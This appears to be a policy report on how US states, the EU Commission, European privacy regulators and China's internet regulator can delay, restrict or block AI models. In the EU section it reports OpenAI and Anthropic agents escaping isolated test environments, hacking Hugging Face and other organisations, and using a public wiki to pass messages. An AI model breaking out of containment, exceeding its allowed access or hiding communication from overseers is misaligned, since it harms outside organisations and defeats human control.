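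An executive order can't repeal a state statute. For that, the administration needs a court to find that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress to pass a law that displaces it. The order did not stop New York from finishing the RAISE Act three months later, or Illinois from passing SB 315. In September 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and in November California was planning to expand SB 53.

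The complaint about "50 discordant" state laws applies only weakly to these three, which share their definitions almost word for word. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, describes them as a state-driven national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. A developer must send incident reports to four offices, two of them in Illinois, under two ordinary deadlines, but it can meet both by filing everywhere within 72 hours.

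All three states have also planned for a federal standard that could replace their own rules. California and New York can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard if it is at least roughly as strict as their own, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, only if that standard also requires comparable independent audits. A federal law with annual audits, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, might qualify if its incident reporting were strict enough.

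A single federal system could improve on separate state systems. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. A federal recipient could compare a company's report with classified intelligence and would be closer to the agencies that can act on it. Congress could also set one definition of an incident for the whole country.

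The loss would be greatest if Congress or a court struck down the state laws without replacing them. Companies could still publish frameworks voluntarily, as several did before 2026, but no state Attorney General could penalise them under these laws for breaking one. Losing the quarterly summaries would matter more, because they are the only regular account of internal use that any of these laws requires a developer to give a government. Companies also have less reason to keep sending them voluntarily, since neither customers nor the public see them.

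## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may restrict the sale of a general-purpose AI model in the EU, or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model and places it on the market. The state offices that receive reports in California, New York and Illinois cannot keep a model off the market. The Commission's AI Office handles supervision under the Act.

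The Act's duties have bound providers of new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must also test the model, protect it against cyberattack, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

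### From a conversation to a recall

The AI Office usually begins with a technical compliance dialogue, a series of meetings about how a company assesses and reduces risk. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, calls these talks "a first tool of choice". The office needs no evidence of a breach to start them, and it can do so while a model is still in training. The company can decline to answer, and a court has nothing to review because nobody has made a decision. Since the talks are private, outsiders can't tell whether they have ever delayed a launch.

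If discussions with a provider aren't enough, Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires the provider to keep, along with anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission still doesn't have to show that the provider has done anything wrong, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request or sends incomplete or misleading answers.

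Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model or appoint independent experts to do it, but only if it cannot judge from the documents whether the provider is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can start a systemic-risk investigation. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

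*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluating models, allows the Commission to demand source code, model weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, which seems to include "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider doesn't learn what the testers tried. The provider may object that an expert lacks independence, but it may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

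Article 93 contains the Commission's strongest powers. The Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if it has carried out an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. The Act calls all of these orders "requests", but a provider that refuses one risks a fine.

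Before the Commission decides, the provider normally has at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can shorten or skip this period in an emergency. The provider can also offer commitments, which might include running all hacking tests on machines with no route to the internet. If the Commission accepts a commitment, it can make it legally binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition law. If the provider breaks its commitment, the Commission can reopen the case.

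These measures apply to the EU market, so a developer could comply with a withdrawal order by blocking users there and still sell the model elsewhere.

### Blocking a launch in an emergency

The implementing regulation also gives the Commission a faster power, which is its clearest means of stopping a model before release. Article 5(3) allows urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. It can act without finishing an investigation or even opening formal proceedings.

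The Commission can use this power only if the provider has infringed the Act, which limits its use before launch. A provider that never told the Commission that its model had passed the compute threshold would already have broken the Act. But a provider can notify the Commission on time, assess the risks carefully and still end up with a dangerous model. A bad test result isn't an infringement in itself, so the Commission would have to argue that the provider had failed to reduce the risk. The provider could answer that it still had time to do so before launch.

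The power may also be open to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the Act, on the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines. A developer could argue that neither article lets the Commission give itself a new power to block a launch. The Commission could reply that it is only applying Article 93 more quickly.

A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke its own procedure or misread the Act. EU judges usually give the Commission some leeway on technical questions, such as how dangerous a model is. Going to court does not suspend the decision. The provider must ask separately for a suspension and show that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. A model kept off the market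 could therefore become obsolete before the court rules. A request for documents may be harder to challenge, because the courts only hear cases against acts that change a company's legal position.

### The Code of Practice as a measure of compliance

The Act gives developers broadly worded duties, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the AI Office's support, sets out specific steps for meeting them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not.

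The Code is voluntary, so the Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking it. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. This is their easiest defence, and they lose it if they ignore the Code. Other companies have to prove that their own methods are adequate. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more requests and more detailed questions.

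The Code also moves some work to before a model's release. A signatory must give the AI Office its safety framework, and then a report on the model's risks by about the time of release. The office does not have to approve either document, so the developer can release the model before officials finish reviewing them. A signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model to the office within five days of learning about it.

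### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

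More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). One set of questions concerned safety and security, and the other mainly copyright and transparency. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went mostly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission would not confirm at the time whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests.

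In September, the Commission began publicly discussing its strongest powers. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks.

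On 11 September, Regnier was asked what the Commission could do about OpenAI's agents. He answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He did not threaten a particular model, and the Commission has not announced a recall since. His answer may still have had some effect, because a company that expects a recall order has a reason to offer commitments early.

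The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. It concerned AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

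Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a Dublin audience on 14 October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission says that on 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

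By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources said it was preparing to do so, possibly in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson did not confirm this, saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

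Opening formal proceedings is the first step towards a possible fine. The Commission can evaluate or restrict a model without opening them, so a decision to do so in December or January would mainly concern what the companies did in the summer. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for testing by 10 September. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model months before the Commission could compel access.

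### Models that are not on the EU market

The two companies' models broke into outside systems during tests, which raises the question of whether the Act applied to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that the Commission can evaluate models "before release". Article 92 doesn't say that a model must be on sale before officials test it, but the Commission can use the article only to enforce duties that already apply or to investigate a model that the Act covers. Whether the Act applies depends on what the company is doing with the model.

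| Situation | Do the provider's duties apply? |
|---|---|
| The company offers the model to EU customers online, in an app or for download | Yes |
| The company sells the model in the EU and runs more tests on it | Probably, because the exclusion for testing covers only the period before a model reaches the market |
| The company is training the model and plans an EU launch | It must notify the Commission if the model passes the compute threshold; lawyers dispute most of the rest |
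| The company uses the model in-house to run a service for customers | Yes, according to the Commission's guidelines, if the model is essential to the service |
| The company uses the model only for its own research | Disputed, with the Act's main articles against it |

The case against the Commission starts with the scope clause, Article 2(1), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) reproduces. The clause covers AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) that a company puts into service, including for its own use. It does not mention putting general-purpose models into service.

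Besides the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8), the Act has a research exemption in Article 2(6) for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the two companies' tests outside the Commission's powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times described the Hugging Face breach as falling into a murky area for the same reason.

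The Commission can treat a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial chatbot might qualify. For this reading, the Commission can rely on Recital 97, as Apollo Research does, and on its own 2025 guidelines.

The research exemption is also limited to models whose *sole* purpose is research, so a company would struggle to use it for a model that also reviews contracts or maintains its servers. The exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The models that hacked Hugging Face were acting in the real world after escaping from an isolated environment, but an escape fits that definition badly.

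Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, gives arguments on both sides of whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them, and treats the question as open. He points out that the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, which suggests that its drafters had internal use in mind. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model on public sale can also automate research for its customers, and a voluntary code can't widen the Act's scope.

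Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach was, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model that the company had never released. This makes the OpenAI case harder for the Commission. Andrš argues that such models may still fall under the Act. If OpenAI used the model only for research, though, the Commission would have to rely largely on a recital to overcome the wording of several articles.

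People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is stronger for a model that later goes on sale. The Commission's guidelines expect the provider to assess risks throughout a model's life, which they treat as beginning with the large pre-training run. Once such a model is on the EU market, officials could ask how the company had contained it during earlier tests, but by then the tests would be over and the public would be using the model.

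No EU court has ruled on the Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's requests, so the inquiry could continue without a ruling. A fine or an order to change how they test models would give the companies a reason to seek a ruling.

### How many people do the work

Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply in mid-2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If the whole unit worked on the August requests, it would have little more than one person for each company that received a request.

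An Article 92 evaluation with access to weights and servers is also harder than reading replies. It requires people who understand a frontier developer's systems, and Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to do it. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. The office's workload has since grown, as it now also enforces rules for AI systems whose maker built the underlying model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

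The office has some outside help. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel to carry out evaluations, and it has recruited Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, which may be its best chance of learning about a model that a company has kept to itself.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, but the pace is not unusual for the Commission. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, began to apply to very large online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first case, against X, within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

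## Privacy regulators that suspended or delayed chatbots in Europe

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, shut two chatbots out of the country more than three years before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to order an AI model off the market. It used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The GDPR has no rules written for language models, but it covers the processing of personal data, which means almost anything a company does with information about identifiable people. A developer processes personal data when it collects web pages that name people, trains a model on those pages, or stores what users type.

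### Who can order a company to stop

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national authority impose a temporary or definitive limit on processing, including a ban. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they write, so a ban on processing the data of people in Italy closes the service there.

Which authority may use this power depends on where the company is based. The authority in the member state where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead on data processing that affects several countries. Google, Meta and many other American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on them. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and each member state's authority can act against it within that state.

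Under an exception in Article 66, an authority that isn't the lead can act alone if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, but only within its own country and for no more than three months. In urgent cases, Irish law also lets the DPC ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing.

The Garante did not need Article 66 for its three bans, because none of the three companies had a recognised EU establishment at the time.

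| Product | What the regulator did | Length of the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Italian ban, 2 February 2023 | More than five months |
| ChatGPT | Italian ban, 30 March 2023 | Four weeks |
| Google Bard | Irish questions before launch, June 2023 | About a month |
| Meta's AI training | Irish talks, June 2024 | Nearly a year |
| X's training of Grok | Irish court application, August 2024 | Permanent for the posts concerned |
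| DeepSeek | Italian ban, 30 January 2025 | Still in force in March 2026 |

### The Italian bans

Replika is a companion chatbot that users can set up as a friend, a therapist or a romantic partner. Its American maker, Luka, is not a frontier developer, but the Garante reused the procedure from this case eight weeks later. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that closed the case, records officials' finding in early 2023 that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block those who made clear that they were children. Officials also found that it gave replies unsuitable for children, some of them sexually explicit.

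Luka blocked access from Italy and twice asked the Garante to lift the ban. In June 2023 the Garante agreed, on six conditions. One was an age check with a "cooling-off period", so that a child who had been refused could not immediately try again with an earlier birth date. Luka also promised to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. In mid-July Luka was still describing what it would do once the service reopened. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, and Luka challenged the fine in court.

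The ChatGPT case began with a bug that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards might also have been visible. Ten days later the Garante's president signed an emergency order, which the full board ratified on 8 April. In it, the Garante went well beyond the bug and objected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, had no legal basis for training on it, produced false information about individuals and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

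Executives and regulators met by video on 5 April. Six days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante Privacy set nine conditions and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and a company spokesman said OpenAI had "met or clarified" the regulator's concerns, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

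OpenAI mostly changed its policies and user controls, not the model itself. It published a privacy policy that covered training, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data, let users opt out of training on their chats, and began asking for a date of birth. It also named "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training, which does not require consent but obliges the company to weigh its interest against people's rights. It offered less to address false statements about individuals. According to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct them and invited people to send in requests. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain a model or remove a capability.

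On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected, how it trained its system and whether it stored the data in China, and gave it 20 days to answer. Two days later DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to the Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Garante called the reply wholly insufficient and issued its ban the same day. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) calls the ban "definitive", although the regulator opened an investigation at the same time and reserved the right to decide otherwise at the end of it.

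The DeepSeek ban applies to the service that the two companies run. DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, which an Italian business can run on its own servers without sending data to China. The January order does not apply to that business, though a privacy regulator could pursue it for misusing personal data.

The Garante doesn't suspend every service with weak age checks. In July 2026 it imposed a €158,000 fine on the American company behind Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists failings much like Replika's, including poor protection of children, but mentions no suspension.

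### Delays that regulators won by asking questions

The Italian bans all came after people had started using the product. The clearest case of a regulator acting before launch is Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini. In June 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to release Bard in the EU within days. The DPC replied that it had not received a detailed briefing or seen the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Although the DPC never issued an order, Google postponed the launch, gave users more information and more control over their data, and released Bard in the EU in mid-July.

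The DPC would have struggled to get the same result with a ban. Before launch, a chatbot has no European users whose conversations a regulator could protect, and when a company only intends to process data, the GDPR's formal tool is a warning. A regulator can ask questions without finding that the company has broken the law. Google also had a reason to wait for the DPC, since a ban soon after launch would have been worse for Google than a month's delay. The American government's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 worked in a similar way, but the DPC could back its questions with a statute and a route to court.

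With Meta, the DPC intervened even earlier in a model's development. In June 2024, after what the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes as intensive engagement, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts from the EU. Meta also held back its Meta AI assistant, arguing that it would be second-rate without European data, and released a limited version in March 2025. Meta began training on the posts in May 2025, with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output.

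Training a model on personal data counts as processing under the GDPR, so the law can apply while a company is still planning the model. A privacy regulator can ask about the training data at that stage, provided that the company is established in the EU or offers services to people there. This is unusual among the powers that European governments hold. By contrast, lawyers still dispute most of what the AI Act requires of a provider before its model reaches the market.

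On 7 May 2024, the social media company X started using Europeans' public posts to help train the chatbot Grok. Talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) failed to stop it, so the DPC went to the High Court in August. No lead authority had taken such a step before, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 8 August, X undertook to stop using posts that it had collected up to 1 August.

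X made the undertaking permanent in September, and the court struck out the case without ruling on whether the training had been lawful. The DPC had acted late. Ms Justice Reynolds pointed out, in remarks published by the Data Protection Commission (2024), that X had not introduced protective measures until months after the processing started and was apparently already using the posts for training. The undertaking did not require X to withdraw or retrain Grok.

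The DPC has since opened two inquiries into Grok, though opening an inquiry does not suspend a service. The April 2025 inquiry concerns the use of public posts for training, and the February 2026 inquiry concerns sexualised images that Grok made of real people, including children.

The Meta and X disputes led the DPC to request an opinion on AI models from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. In the opinion, adopted in December 2024, the Board said that an authority may sometimes order a company to erase a model that it trained on unlawfully processed data. That would be a much stronger remedy than any the regulators used in these cases.

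### What a privacy ban cannot do

A privacy regulator needs a reason connected with personal data to suspend a chatbot. If a chatbot could help a user break into a hospital's network, the Garante could not ban it for that reason alone. It might find some other fault, such as a missing privacy notice, but the company could then fix that fault and reopen with the dangerous capability intact. In the Replika case, however, the Garante used rules on children's data to change what a chatbot would talk about. It could do this because the harm was closely tied to who the users were.

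The bans also apply only within the country that imposes them. OpenAI blocked connections from Italy, but people there could still use ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. The changes a company makes to end a ban can apply more widely. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the Garante as saying that OpenAI had extended its new information to people across Europe and, in some cases, beyond.

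Courts may also refuse to stop a product. In May 2025 a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order against Meta's training plans. The court refused, finding after a preliminary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Hamburg's data protection authority had also started an urgency procedure against Meta under Article 66, but dropped it soon after the ruling.

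### How OpenAI escaped its fine

The Garante continued to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT came back. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to pay for a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The regulator found, among other things, that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without identifying a legal basis for training and had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach. OpenAI appealed the decision, which it called "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

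On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision by the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its formal case. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish regulator at that point. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision.

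The Garante had argued that only continuing violations should move to Ireland. It sent its file on those to the DPC and kept the violations that had ended before the subsidiary gained recognition. The judge replied that this would make a court study the merits of a case just to decide who had jurisdiction, and would split one company's conduct between several regulators.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the judgment, finds this unconvincing. It argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there, so by removing Italy's jurisdiction the court may have left nobody able to punish the launch of ChatGPT. About a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all the pending cases by setting up an office in one member state shortly before the first fine. The objection is strong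 for past conduct but weaker for a service that is still running, because the new lead authority could act on the company's continuing conduct.

The judgment did not affect the 2023 ban, and the court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case. But Italy could not easily repeat that ban today. OpenAI now has a lead authority in Dublin, so the Garante would have to show urgency under Article 66 of the GDPR, and its order would lapse after three months at most. While the court's reasoning was still unpublished, the Garante said it could not decide whether to appeal.

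### Whether the interventions were worth it

From the first day, some lawyers thought Italy's ChatGPT ban was a mistake. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called the order hasty and thinly reasoned, and said it failed to address the fundamental questions about AI and privacy law. Meta described the pause in its training as a setback for European innovation. According to PPC Land (2026), Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has argued that the GDPR raises data costs for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. That figure covers far more than chatbots, so it doesn't measure the cost of these delays.

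Critics can also point out that the regulators have made little law. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's article, Italy had issued the only final decision by any European authority on the launch period, and the Rome court had just annulled it. That count leaves out the Garante's fine against Luka over Replika. But no European court has used these cases to settle what a developer must do before training a chatbot on people's data.

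The same article gives the best defence of the regulators, that they got results without fines. The DPC likewise presented X's undertaking as a protection for users across the EU. The timing supports this defence in OpenAI's case, because the company introduced its opt-out form and age check within a month of the ban, as conditions for returning. But the article goes too far in saying that the industry would have made none of its changes voluntarily. For example, it counts OpenAI's European presence among the effects of the investigations, but OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order.

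Users made modest gains. They can now object to the use of their data, and children face at least a basic age check, though they can get past many of these by lying. Italians lost ChatGPT for four weeks in exchange, which seems reasonable. Meta's eleven-month pause is harder to judge, because Europeans waited longer for a product and Meta trained on their posts in the end.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to clarify when developers may train on personal data. If legislators accept legitimate interest as a sufficient basis for most training, privacy regulators will find it harder to intervene at the training stage, and almost no one else has been able to act that early.

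## China's approval before public launch

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to test generative AI services capable of swaying public opinion and file them with the state before offering them to the public. The regulator therefore does not have to persuade a company to delay a chatbot, as Ireland's did with Google's Bard. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system and had accepted 1,245 services by 31 October 2026.

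### Which services need clearance

The rules come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with six other central government bodies. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing if a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define that phrase, but it plainly covers a chatbot that millions of people can ask about politics and probably doesn't cover a tool that only removes background noise from recordings.

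The "filing" in Article 17 works as an approval in practice, although the article doesn't call it one and nothing in the Measures expressly requires a company to wait for an answer. Officials can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the problem, and can suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. Live products must also display the name and filing number of the model they use, so anyone can see which products lack a filing number.

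Under Article 19 of the Measures, inspectors can make a provider explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work. The Measures do not require inspectors to suspect a violation first. The Measures give a rejected company no route of appeal, though general administrative law may.

### What the tests look for

The details are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. China classes the standard as recommended, but a company that ignores it takes a risk because, according to its introduction, it supports the filing process.

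The standard lists 31 types of risk and tells providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also sets a minimum number of questions for each type, which gives these totals:

| Group of risks | Types | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 450 |
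| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 140 |
| Failing in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the question bank and read the model's answers. Software then checks the answers to at least 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

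Testers use two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, to check what the model refuses to answer. It should refuse the questions in the first bank, which mostly invite illegal content, and answer those in the second. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss China. If testers draw 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 from the second.

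The standard also covers training data. Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, it must check again. It also needs contracts for the data it buys, records of the data it collects itself, and a lawful basis (usually consent) for using personal information. These requirements can affect a model long before launch, because a company that didn't keep records during training will struggle to produce them for the filing.

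It is hard to know how strictly officials apply these requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that its stricter measures are enforceable in an industry where competition is fierce and models change quickly.

### From the provincial office to the national list

A company applies through the CAC's office in its own province, and the national CAC completes the filing. The company must also make a separate algorithm filing with the central regulator. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners call this a "dual filing" requirement (Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*). The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, on which the standard builds, is written for companies that assess their own services, but officials and outside evaluators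 can use the same tests.

A company whose product directly calls another company's filed model, such as through a programming interface, only has to register the product with the local office. So a travel agency that adds a filed chatbot to its app doesn't have to put the underlying model through the national process again.

Both lists have grown quickly. The early figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

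| Date | Services filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | Not given |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, or about 15 a week. Three were for services that run on a phone, and one was for a service that imitates a human companion. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot had completed the process by spring 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

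Beijing has more filed models than any other city. Officials there said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). The figure may leave out the time companies spend preparing, and companies in other cities may wait longer.

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024 but did not get regulatory approval in China until July 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026). The regulator may not have caused the whole delay, because Apple also had to reach agreements with Baidu and Alibaba, its reported partners in China.

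The CAC counts only successful filings in its notices, so outsiders can't tell how many applications it refuses or how many companies give up. More is public about enforcement after launch. In July 2026 the CAC said that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Fewer than 2,000 services and products had completed filing or registration by the end of August, so most of the 14,000 must have reached the public without either. Some may not have needed to file or register, but the number suggests that many small developers launch first and hope to avoid detection.

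### Content tests and dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks is about a model helping to build weapons, breaking into computer networks or escaping its developer's control. A tester could put bomb instructions under "endangering national security" or under content that other laws prohibit. But the tests measure how a model answers questions, not what it can do. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions may still have strong hacking abilities that someone could use by getting past the refusals.

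The standard requires some ordinary security work, such as looking for backdoors in the model and keeping the training system separate from the one that serves users. After an important upgrade, the company must repeat the safety assessment in-house, but the standard does not require it to check whether the upgrade made the model much better at cyberattacks.

The Carnegie Endowment found in 2023 that information control was a central goal of China's main AI rules, including the draft Interim Measures. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* describes political requirements as increasingly part of how companies design and run AI systems.

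Chinese officials have begun to talk about wider dangers. In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports. A month later the commerce ministry said that AI should always remain under human control. Neither statement added a test to the filing process.

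People who want governments to approve frontier models before release can cite the Chinese system as evidence against the objection that officials could never keep up with the number of models. The CAC handles hundreds of filings a year, and the industry has kept growing. At least in Beijing, the average delay is short enough for most companies to plan around.

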